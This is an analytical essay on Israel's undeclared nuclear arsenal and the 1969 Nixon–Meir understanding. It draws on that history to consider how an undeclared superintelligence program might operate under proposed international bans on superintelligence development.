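# Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal and the prospect of undeclared superintelligence programs

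## Background: an undeclared arsenal and a proposed norm against superintelligence

Israel is one of nine states with nuclear weapons, and the only one that has never acknowledged having them. Its governments neither confirm nor deny that the arsenal exists, a policy that scholars call opacity (in Hebrew, *amimut*) and newspapers more often call nuclear ambiguity. The United States, Israel's closest ally, has accepted the policy since 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding about it.

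Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2025, several groups proposed that governments forbid its development or deter one another from attempting it. Nobody has yet turned these proposals into a rule. If such a rule took hold, a state or firm that still wanted superintelligence might build it without admitting it and let others draw their own conclusions, roughly as Israel did with nuclear weapons. Whether that could work depends on how the Israeli arrangement works and how closely a superintelligence program resembles a nuclear one.

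### The arsenal and how outsiders estimate it

Few people who study the matter doubt that the weapons exist. Kristensen and Norris (2014), in *Israeli nuclear weapons, 2014*, wrote that "friend and foe alike" accept Israel as a nuclear-armed state, and that it has been one for nearly half a century. The number of weapons is much less certain. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* that Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which tracks nuclear forces, estimated about 90 warheads in November 2026, the same as in 2021. *World nuclear forces*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a total of about 12,187 weapons for the nine nuclear-armed states at the start of 2026, so Israel would own less than 1% of them.

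Researchers reach the figure of 90 indirectly. Israel makes plutonium, the explosive material for its warheads, in a reactor near the desert town of Dimona, and publishes nothing about the output. Analysts calculate it from what they can infer about the reactor, whose power level they do not know. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964-2020* (2021) estimates 830 kilograms of plutonium by December 2020, give or take 100. The same calculations suggest that the reactor could make enough tritium, a hydrogen isotope that boosts a warhead's yield, for about a hundred advanced weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by early 2025. That would be enough for 160 to 250 warheads, according to Israel National News' *Study* (2026), a summary of the FAS paper. These figures imply five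 kilograms per warhead at the low end and four at the high end.

Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimate 90 warheads rather than 200 because they treat the plutonium stock as an upper limit on the number of warheads. Some of the plutonium is probably in reserve, and a state has little use for more warheads than its missiles, aircraft and submarines can carry. They estimate that Israel has up to 50 Jericho ballistic missiles. At four to five kilograms each, 90 warheads would contain 360 to 450 kilograms of plutonium, between a third and a little over half of the stock.

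Others have guessed much higher. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) collected figures from 80 to 400 weapons, including 200 from Colin Powell, a former US secretary of state, and judged plutonium the best-founded basis for an estimate. The FAS number deserves more weight than most of the larger ones because readers can check the reasoning behind it. But it relies partly on a judgement about how many warheads a state with these missiles and aircraft would want, and a mistake there could make the number wrong by a factor of two. Satellite images have shown the largest building project at Dimona in decades and, in 2026, a new round structure about as wide as the existing reactor, but the FAS researchers cannot tell what the work is for, so the images do not settle the size of the arsenal.

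Israel itself provides no information about the arsenal. Its official position, as worded by The Jerusalem Post, is that it will not be "the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into ...". This stops short of a denial because it leaves open what "introduce" means. American and Israeli officials clashed over that point before the 1969 understanding. Israelis can still read about the arsenal under this policy. The Israeli news site ynet covered the FAS paper, including its warhead count and satellite pictures, in *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026) ("New round structure at Dimona"), and the censor approved the details for publication.

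### What the NPT forbids, and to whom

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main legal form of the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), nuclear-weapon states may not transfer such weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire them or seek help in making them, and must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, including inspections. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

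Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. A state that built a bomb without exploding one, or first tested after the cut-off, does not qualify. Under the treaty, Israel is therefore a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many warheads it has. It could join only as one, which in practice would mean giving up the arsenal and letting inspectors into Dimona.

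Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nothing in the text forbids its nuclear program, because the duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state fall only on a "Party to the Treaty". The treaty does affect Israel by restricting what members can do for it. Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state towards a bomb, whether or not that state is a member. Article III bars members from supplying such states with nuclear material, or the equipment to make it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

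Israel does break a norm, the shared expectation that no further state will acquire nuclear weapons. Only a handful of countries have stayed out of the NPT, and in 1995 its members decided to keep it in force indefinitely, so few international norms are more widely shared. Breaking the norm has different consequences from breaking the treaty. If an NPT member secretly builds a bomb, the IAEA can report the violation to the UN Security Council. Israel is not a member, so other governments have grounds to complain about its conduct but can decide for themselves whether to do so.

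### Concealment, opacity and open defiance

Concealment means keeping others from knowing that a program exists. Israel at first hid its work at Dimona, for about a decade, and told American officials that the site was a textile factory, as NewsNation recounts in *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*. Opacity means that others know of the capability or firmly believe in it, but the owner does not admit it. This has been Israel's position for more than half a century. Open defiance means breaking the norm in public, by announcement or by an act that nobody can explain away, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

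An undeclared program may be either concealed or opaque, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two. Harden (1997), in *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East*, already complained of confusion over the terms. Real cases can also be hard to classify. South Africa built nuclear weapons without saying so. Choi (2017), in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy*, classes it with Israel as opaque, but notes that other governments were not convinced it had the weapons until it announced that it was dismantling them. If opacity requires others to believe that the weapons exist before they are declared, South Africa was closer to concealment.

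Concealment and opacity end in different ways. A single defector or satellite photograph can end concealment in a day. Opacity can survive such exposure because it does not depend on ignorance. It ends with an admission or a triggering event, meaning a visible act, such as a nuclear test, that obliges other states to respond under law or an earlier commitment.

Benjamin Frankel coined the term "opaque proliferation" in 1987 and developed it with Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program. Cohen and Frankel (1990), in *Opaque nuclear proliferation*, contrasted it with the visible route that the United States took in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb program. In Choi's summary that route has eight stages. It begins with reactors and trained staff, goes on to weapons-grade material and bomb design, and reaches a full-scale test and a political declaration at stage four. Delivery systems,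 doctrine, a large arsenal and deployment come afterwards. An opaque proliferator stops before stage four or skips it. Choi gives seven characteristics of such states from Cohen and Frankel's article:

- They conduct no nuclear tests.
- They deny possessing nuclear weapons.
- They make no direct nuclear threats against other countries.
- They have no military doctrine for nuclear weapons.
- They do not deploy nuclear weapons.
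- They have no open debate on nuclear policy.
- They keep the nuclear program separate from other national policies.

Israel fits most of these criteria, though some only if read loosely. Its policy today is to neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons, although in 1997 Harden could still report that Israel, India and Pakistan all officially said they were able to build them but had not done so. Israel may well have deployed some, since it has dozens of mobile launchers for missiles that can probably carry nuclear warheads. The criteria make most sense as a description of a state's public conduct rather than its actual arsenal.

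Cohen and Frankel attributed opacity to the nonproliferation norm. Once the NPT was in place, openly building nuclear weapons violated international expectations, so latecomers had to be vague about theirs. Choi objects that India, Pakistan and North Korea tested openly anyway, and suggests further motives for opacity. A state may fear an attack before its weapons are ready, as happened to Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, or worry that disclosure would push its neighbours into an arms race. The objection seems right within limits, since norms discourage openness but don't always prevent it.

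### Where a norm against superintelligence stands

No treaty forbids a superintelligence bid, meaning a deliberate effort by a state or firm to build superintelligence. Leading firms state this aim openly, in contrast to Israel's nuclear opacity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that many AI companies have a stated goal of building systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Some company leaders also discuss the danger publicly. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because he believes others would build it without him.

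The norm against superintelligence is so far only a set of proposals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, but it is not binding and does not specify what would count as a violation. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published earlier that year, proposes deterrence instead of a ban, with states standing ready to sabotage one another's bids for a decisive lead.

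The third proposal, a November 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the full text of a draft international agreement. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, form its Executive Council and try to bring in every other state. The central limit is on the computation used to train an AI model, which engineers estimate in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit.

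A cap on computation would not hold by itself, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. For verification, the measures by which parties check that the others comply, it relies mainly on chips. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

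The MIRI draft would leave a state with an undeclared superintelligence program less room than the NPT left Israel. The NPT recognises five lawful owners of nuclear weapons, while the draft would recognise no lawful owner of superintelligence, although Washington and Beijing would hold most of the power over the rules. More importantly, the NPT places no duties on a state that never joins. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries, and they provide for sanctions and, if needed, the disruption of superintelligence projects. Like Israel, a government that stayed outside the agreement would break no promise, but it could not expect the members to leave it alone.

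Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist, and that advances in AI could make its limits less effective. Because that will is missing, nobody has much reason yet to keep a superintelligence program undeclared. Silence makes it harder for a firm to attract investors, customers and researchers, and denies a state prestige. It is worthwhile only when admission would bring something worse, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies. Similarly, the five states that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1964 tested it and said so, while opacity began with later nuclear states, as the norm against proliferation hardened.

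Programs can be secret without any norm against them. The Manhattan Project was secret, and companies guard their methods from competitors. Opacity requires that a state face some penalty for admitting to its program, but the penalty need not come from a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* envisages rival governments making a credible threat to sabotage any open bid for superintelligence. Under such a threat, a state might have good reason to stop talking about its program even if the program were entirely legal.

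## How Israel got the bomb and the United States agreed not to say so

Israel's nuclear program moved from concealment to opacity in about twelve years, from the start of work at Dimona in 1958 to the end of American pressure in early 1970. Israel managed the concealment mostly on its own, but opacity required the cooperation of the United States, which could have made public what it had guessed and decided in 1969 not to.

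### Dimona and the American visits

France supplied much of what Israel could not make for itself. The two governments had grown close while planning the Suez campaign of 1956, and in 1957 they agreed that French firms would build a reactor in the Negev desert. French companies also helped with an underground plant for separating plutonium, which was stronger evidence than the reactor that Israel intended to build a bomb. A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste, and the plutonium can't be used in a bomb until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel and extracts it. Israel could have presented a reactor alone as a research project, but a reactor with its own separation plant and no power station would have been much harder to explain.

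*Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), a history based on declassified American papers, reports that Israel began building a nuclear site in secret in 1958 and that the United States did not identify it until December 1960. American diplomats had seen the site from a helicopter that September, and an Israeli finance ministry official told them it was a textile plant. Other Israelis called it a metallurgical research centre. When the story reached the newspapers in December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Israel was building a research reactor for peaceful purposes. The next month, American intelligence officials reviewed their failure and concluded that they could have recognised the site at least a year earlier from information they already held.

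The reactor stayed secret for less than three years. After that, Israel had to hide what it was for and, above all, the separation plant. This smaller secret was much easier to keep.

President John F. Kennedy took the matter seriously because he expected 20 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a decade or two if nobody acted. If Washington could not restrain a small, friendly country, it would have trouble persuading West Germany and others to do without the bomb. He raised Dimona with Ben-Gurion in New York in May 1961, shortly after two American scientists had toured the site and found nothing to contradict the Israeli account. In the spring of 1963 he pressed much harder, in letters that asked for regular visits and warned that American support for Israel would suffer if Washington could not get reliable information on the reactor. Ben-Gurion resigned that June, before the sharpest letter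 reached him, and historians disagree about whether the pressure played a part.

Kennedy then made the same demands of the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. He wanted visits twice a year, access to every part of the site and enough time for a thorough examination. Eshkol agreed to visits but left their frequency vague, and from January 1964 American teams came about once a year. Israel treated them as guests rather than inspectors. It chose the date, often a Saturday, when few staff were at work, and showed the team round in a day.

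The teams found no separation plant. *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2020) recounts that the January 1965 visit found no weapons-related activity, although American officials had grounds for suspicion by then. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave the best-known explanation to The Sunday Times of London in 1986. He described a plant several storeys deep beneath an ordinary-looking building, and said the staff had walled off the elevators down to it before the Americans arrived. His account of the plant was first-hand and he had photographs, but he started work at Dimona years after the last visit, so his account of the walled-off elevators was second-hand.

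The American visitors could not insist on looking behind a false wall, and the team of July 1969 complained that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. Its members from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that conducted the visits, partly blamed Washington. *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the National Security Archive's collection of documents from the period, records their view that the US government "is not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". They did not feel authorised to ask directly relevant questions.

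The visits may have helped Israel. Each one that found nothing gave American officials a reason to believe Israel's official account, and Israeli diplomats could point to the visits when challenged. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel had reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 and had decided not to test. In January 1968, the State Department's official view was still that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon". Some intelligence officials thought politics had shaped that judgement.

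Meanwhile, Israeli officials told the Americans in 1966 that keeping Egypt uncertain was the best way to prevent an Egyptian arms buildup, according to a US memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1966). They had begun to argue for something other than secrecy, since Egypt would be uncertain only if it already suspected a good deal.

### What it means to "introduce" a nuclear weapon

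In a memorandum of understanding with the United States in March 1965, Israel pledged that it would not be the first power in the Middle East to introduce nuclear weapons, but neither country defined "introduce." This caused little trouble until 1968, when Israel asked to buy 50 F-4 Phantoms, the most advanced American fighter-bombers, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Eshkol and President Lyndon Johnson discussed both subjects in January 1968 without formally connecting them. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* explains that the two issues came into conflict ten months later, when Johnson's officials had to settle the terms of the sale.

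Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated for the United States. Before the talks, he proposed requiring Israel to acquire no nuclear weapons without American consent, accept inspections twice a year and sign the NPT, according to the State Department's *F-4 Negotiations with Israel*. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador and a future prime minister, refused. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that Israel had come to buy 50 Phantoms and not to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel".

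The two men then argued about what the pledge meant. Warnke held that a country introduces nuclear weapons when it possesses all the physical components of one. Rabin said, as a personal view based on his military experience, that introduction required a test or some official public acknowledgement. On Rabin's reading, Israel could own any number of finished bombs without breaking its pledge, as long as it neither tested nor publicly acknowledged them. Warnke told one of the two historians years later that when he heard this he realised Israel already had the bomb.

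He also had other evidence. On 5 November he told Rabin that the United States had "facts" about the program that had come as a "surprise and shock". Rabin asked what they were, but the answer is still secret (Burr and Cohen 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*).

Johnson told Warnke to drop the demand for an agreed definition, and the sale went through with an exchange of letters in which each side kept its own definition. In its letter, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the United States repeated Israel's pledge and stated its position that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. It also treated any breach of the pledge as grounds for cancelling the sale. Under these terms, Washington could have stopped the Phantom sale as soon as it concluded that Israel had a bomb.

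Rabin's definition had some merit, although it looks like sophistry. A weapon does not need a public test to be usable, and the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima was of an untested design. But much of what Washington feared, such as an Arab demand for Soviet nuclear protection, would follow from what Israel's neighbours knew about its weapons rather than from the weapons themselves. Outsiders can also observe tests and announcements. To apply Warnke's definition, the United States would have needed to know what was in the buildings at Dimona, which five years of visits had failed to establish. The weakness of Rabin's definition was that Israel alone would control whether the pledge was broken, since only Israel could decide to test or announce a weapon.

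A ban on superintelligence would have the same problem if it relied on a word like "develop" or "deploy". The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this by limiting computation, which outsiders have some chance of estimating.

### The 1969 review and the case for pressure

Warnke stayed on for a few weeks after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, and on 15 February he sent a long memorandum to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird. He called Israel's program the "single most dangerous phenomenon in an area dangerous enough without nuclear weapons" and urged a "serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to stop it, beginning with an approach from the president himself. Laird made the same case and asked for a meeting at the White House. In March he wrote that the developments "should, if at all possible, be stopped".

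Joseph Sisco, who ran Middle Eastern affairs at the State Department, read the intelligence the same way but doubted the United States could do much. He thought Israel might be following a "last wire" approach, with every component ready and only final assembly and testing still to come. To stop that, he believed, Washington would have to openly threaten its whole relationship with Israel and accept a strong political backlash at home. He thought anything less, such as bargaining with arms deliveries, would be "futile and probably counterproductive".

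On 11 April, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a formal study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He kept the group small and left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which would normally have handled such a matter. Burr and Cohen suspect he feared its director would side with Laird. Kissinger was already treating what Washington knew and what the region knew as separate problems, and he asked officials to consider three situations: the present one, one in which the United States knew that Israel had completed a device but the Arabs did not, and one in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy.

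The departments reported on 30 May. Their paper is in the same declassified file as Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a report to Nixon by Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Both departments wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how to get it to do so.

The Defense Department wanted to threaten to withhold conventional arms from Israel, and put the chance of success without a public confrontation at about 75%. Its officials reasoned that Israel's generals would not give up assured deliveries from their preferred supplier for nuclear-armed missiles, and that Israel would find it hard to criticize the American position publicly. They admitted that no agreement could bind Israel permanently, but thought that halting production would help. They also reasoned that if Israel signed a promise,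 a later government that changed course would have to break it and risk a clash with Washington.

They also wanted Israel to stop work on the Jericho, a French-designed ballistic missile with a range of about 300 miles. Such a missile was too expensive for delivering ordinary explosives, so other countries would assume that it carried nuclear warheads, and the effect might be the same whether or not the warheads existed.

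The State Department preferred to start with persuasion and leave the possibility of sanctions unspoken. If Israel were cut off from conventional arms, it might pursue nuclear weapons faster, and it would be hard to justify denying aircraft to a country under Arab attack. Officials also expected to need their influence over Israel for a peace settlement with its neighbours, and using that influence to stop the nuclear program would leave less for the settlement. The department's paper conceded, however, that the longer the United States waited, the harder the program would be to stop.

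Both departments were willing to let Israel keep part of its nuclear program. The State Department would have accepted an Israeli signature on the NPT with a tacit understanding that the treaty allowed work short of a completed explosive device. At a meeting on 26 June David Packard, the deputy defense secretary and the leading advocate of pressure, said that if Israel signed and gave suitable assurances "we could live with a secret research and development program". Most of the officials involved were trying to hold Israel a few steps short of a finished bomb, but it may already have been too late. The CIA's representative told the same meeting that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

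In *Memorandum from Deputy Secretary of Defense, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, sent to Laird on 14 July, Packard (1969) proposed that he and Richardson meet Rabin and raise the NPT and Israel's nuclear intentions without explicitly mentioning the Phantoms. If Rabin stonewalled, they would call him back and tell him that silence raised questions about future arms supplies. Packard believed that without such pressure the United States would be drawn into "a conspiracy with Israel", leaving matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands.

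The group asked for assurances that Israel would sign and ratify the NPT by the end of the year, confirm privately that "introduction" meant physical possession, and not produce or deploy the Jericho.

### Kissinger's fallback and Nixon's refusal

In a memorandum to Nixon dated 19 July, Kissinger recommended seeking the same three assurances but limiting the one on missiles to deployment, because Israel had a sovereign right to produce them, according to the Nixon Foundation's summary. He did not expect the treaty to change much inside Dimona. In a passage quoted by Ynetnews, he wrote that Israel could sign and go on making warheads in secret. Asking for a signature was useful because it would give the United States something it could raise in public.

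He worried most about publicity. He thought public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself", because it might lead the Soviet Union to offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee and so draw the superpowers further into the region. He therefore suggested that, although the United States would ideally halt Israeli possession, it might "at a minimum" want just to keep possession "from becoming an established international fact".

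The famous phrase appears again in the file, in a paper that weighs this aim against the alternatives. Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, concludes that keeping Israeli possession from becoming such a fact "may come very close to describing what we really want". Kissinger reasoned that the United States could not control the state of the program and might not want to try, and that Israel might already have weapons. Washington might only be able to persuade the Israelis to "keep what they have secret". That would be enough, because the international consequences "are not triggered until it becomes public knowledge".

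The same page contains the case against telling Israel that this was the aim. The United States would be accepting complicity, since it would in effect be saying that it knew what Israel had but would ignore it and deliver the Phantoms, provided Israel did not announce anything. That record would be hard to defend for a government that professed to oppose proliferation. Packard had used the word "conspiracy" for much the same thing five days earlier. The paper also warned that Israel could then let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without violating any pledge, which is roughly the position Israel has been in ever since.

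Kissinger also saw the problem with using the Phantoms to pressure Israel. Israel would not take the Americans seriously unless they were ready to withhold something it needed. But if they withheld the aircraft and Israel complained in public, the administration would have to either keep quiet and look indefensible or explain its reason. Israel365 News' *Declassified Nixon-era Documents Show US Eager to Curb Israeli Nuclear Ambitions* quotes him as saying that if it explained, "we will be the ones to make Israel's possession of nuclear weapons public". The punishment would then have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Any government that fears the disclosure of an undeclared program more than the program itself will find it hard to punish the owner openly.

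Nixon decided against using the aircraft. On 16 July Kissinger told Richardson by telephone that the president was "leery" of it. Historians long doubted whether the July memorandum reached Nixon, and in 2014 Burr and Cohen still found no evidence of how Kissinger had used it. The source notes in the State Department's *The Rogers Plan* now answer part of the question. They show that Kissinger sent it for action and that Nixon approved a 19 July memorandum with guidance for the talks with Rabin.

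It is less certain why Nixon refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts* judges that cancelling the sale would have been politically disastrous at home. Nixon also cared little for the treaty his officials were invoking. In February he had agreed to ratify it but had forbidden any plan to press other countries to sign. Kissinger had told two of his staff that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. The National Security Archive's *Don't Like That Israel Has the Bomb?* adds that Nixon seems to have found proliferation tolerable among close allies, and may have reassured some Israelis before he took office. Nothing yet declassified shows which of these motives mattered most.

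Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July, but they had no threat to make. Richardson read a stern statement calling an Israeli bomb a tragedy for the Middle East and a direct threat to American security, and asked for the three assurances. Rabin said the treaty was "under study" and would not discuss what "introduction" meant. He pointed to the Dimona visits, which gave the Americans "a close look at what Israel is doing in the nuclear field". A month later he said Israel had not replied because its election was approaching. Golda Meir, who had become prime minister that spring, would raise the matter with Nixon in person.

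### Nixon and Meir, 26 September 1969

By the time Meir arrived, the State Department had written in its briefing papers that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Israel also had several prototypes of the Jericho missile, and American intelligence had evidence of finished launch sites. The department still advised Nixon to ask Israel not to possess nuclear weapons, to sign the treaty and to forgo missiles. It warned that if an Israeli bomb became known, most countries would hold the United States responsible, "however unjustly".

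Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September while Kissinger was in another meeting. Nixon later told Walworth Barbour, the American ambassador to Israel, that he had dictated a record of the conversation. When officials asked to see it, Kissinger wrote on their request that he had never seen it. Rabin wrote in his memoirs that the understandings were informal and that nobody recorded them. Geronik (2018) says that both leaders documented the conversation afterwards but that the original records are in neither country's national archives. Meir refused to quote Nixon and never discussed what he had said.

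The best evidence comes from Kissinger's reports to Nixon in the following weeks. According to Kissinger, Nixon had told Meir that his primary concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and conduct no nuclear test program. The word "visible" gave Rabin what Warnke had refused him ten months earlier. Kissinger also recorded that Meir had put off the NPT until after the election and had said Israel would not deploy missiles for at least three years.

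Cohen and Burr infer the rest. They suppose that Nixon asked for candour and that Meir acknowledged, openly or tacitly, that Israel had reached a weapons capability. They also think she may have described the bomb as a last resort for a nation haunted by the Holocaust. They offer this as informed speculation, and it has some support. Since the early 1960s Meir had thought that Israel should tell the Americans the truth and explain its reasons. In 1992 Nixon told a television interviewer that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb, but would not say how he knew. By 2014 Cohen and Burr were describing as fact a secret deal in which Washington would tolerate the arsenal provided that Israel never admitted to it in public, although no record of the meeting had appeared in the meantime. Their confidence rests mainly on how the two governments behaved afterwards, which is good evidence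 of an understanding but weaker evidence of what Nixon and Meir said to each other.

Rabin answered Richardson's three questions informally in early October. Asked whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, he said it would "not become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own formulation. On the other two questions, Rabin said that Israel would deploy no strategic missiles until at least 1972 and that the next government would consider the NPT.

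On 15 October Rabin gave Richardson a formal version, in which introduction now meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Rabin noted that this followed the language of the NPT. Richardson told Nixon that the reply did not directly answer the question. He also noticed that by promising not to deploy missiles for three years, Israel had in effect confirmed that it meant to deploy them eventually.

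Rabin did not say what he meant by the borrowed language. Israel had conceded what Warnke wanted if it was accepting Article II, the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, but nothing if it was relying on the definition in Article IX, with its 1967 cut-off.

Kissinger chose to read Israel's reply generously and advised Nixon to treat it as roughly equivalent to Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November he explained that the administration could then say for the record that Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defined one, which would supply "a rationale for standing down". He does not seem to have been deceived, since he had asked Rabin the obvious question and received no answer. He wanted wording that would end the argument inside his own government.

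The argument formally ended on 23 February 1970, when Rabin met Kissinger alone and told him that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". Rabin also asked for an assurance that Washington would not link the treaty to arms sales. Kissinger recorded that he was noncommittal and promised to pass the message on.

### What each side did afterwards

The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them. In mid-1970 a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one. Laird later recalled that Kissinger, afraid of being outvoted, kept the proposal off the agenda of the committee that would have considered it. Harold Saunders of the National Security Council staff had already suggested that the three or four people carrying out the president's policy should know what it was, but apparently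 they never did. In this first period, much of the American government kept to the understanding because officials did not know it existed.

This silence later became a habit that officials followed knowingly. In 1975 a congressman asked what the State Department knew about Israel's program. The CIA believed that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, but the department would not say so even in a classified hearing. Officials feared that a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact". Kissinger had reasoned similarly in 1969, but by now officials were worried about what the United States itself might say. American diplomats also gave Israel some protection at NPT review conferences.

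Israel also kept its side of the agreement. It did not announce or openly display its nuclear capability, even at the worst moments of the 1973 war, when Egyptian and Syrian forces had taken it by surprise.

The exchange favored Israel. By September 1969 Israel probably had the weapons or could assemble them quickly, and it had chosen not to test nearly three years before Nixon asked it not to. The pause on missiles was a small concession, since Rabin himself attributed it partly to a French arms embargo. Israel's real concession was that it could no longer test to improve its designs, or announce the arsenal to frighten an enemy, without embarrassing its main supplier of arms. The United States gave up a decade-old effort to stop the program, though that effort had achieved very little and Nixon did not want to continue it.

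Because the two governments had no agreed text, neither could accuse the other of breaking a clause. Each could still harm the other, Israel by testing a nuclear weapon and the United States by publishing what it knew. The terms were as follows, though the American promises are inferred largely from how the United States acted.

What Israel brought and received:

- Inputs: a weapons capability that was complete or nearly so, a program it had managed to keep out of sight, and its pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons.
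- Promises: no test, no declaration and no other visible act, together with no operational missiles for about three years. It never promised not to possess the weapons.
- Benefits: it kept the arsenal and received the Phantoms. The visits to Dimona stopped, as did American pressure to join the NPT, and its neighbours remained uncertain without having official grounds to respond.

What the United States brought and received:

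- Inputs: the aircraft, a contractual right to cancel them, and intelligence that it could have made public.
- Promises: to stop pressing Israel on the treaty and on possession, and to say nothing official about the weapons. No known document commits it to either, and Kissinger avoided giving Rabin a direct assurance about arms sales.
- Benefits: no public Israeli bomb that might bring a Soviet guarantee to the Arab states, no fight in Congress over the Phantoms, and a file showing that it had asked Israel the right questions and received answers it could describe as satisfactory.

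## What kept the silence in place, and where similar silences broke

Golda Meir and Richard Nixon both left office in 1974, with no written agreement to pass on to their successors. Since then, a technician has published photographs of Israel's weapons work, an American satellite has recorded what may have been an Israeli test, and an Israeli prime minister has included Israel in a list of nuclear states. The silence has continued through all of this. The two governments still control which statements count as official, although they lost control of the information long ago. Most of the consequences they want to avoid would follow only from an official statement or an undeniable test.

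### Censorship, prosecution and the missing test

Israeli editors must submit articles on certain security subjects, including nuclear weapons, to a military censor before they publish. The censor's powers come from emergency regulations that Britain issued in 1945, when it governed Palestine. Since 1989 Israel's Supreme Court has allowed deletions only where publication would almost certainly cause real harm to national security. Newspapers can write about the arsenal if they attribute the facts to foreign sources. Ynet's 2018 article *How US presidents promised not to pressure Israel* therefore refers to Israel's "alleged nuclear arsenal" and cites "foreign reports". Its readers learn about as much as foreigners do, but no Israeli institution has confirmed any of it.

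Israel also organised the program so that there would be little to leak. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019), a study of how Israel controls its nuclear weapons, describes a two-layer structure that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol set up in 1966. The head of the publicly known Atomic Energy Commission also ran a classified body that did the weapons work. Shalheveth Freier, who headed the commission during the 1973 war, told Cohen that he had ordered his staff to stop communicating in writing. Cohen recounts this in an essay for the National Security Archive and adds that Israel keeps the commission's archives completely sealed.

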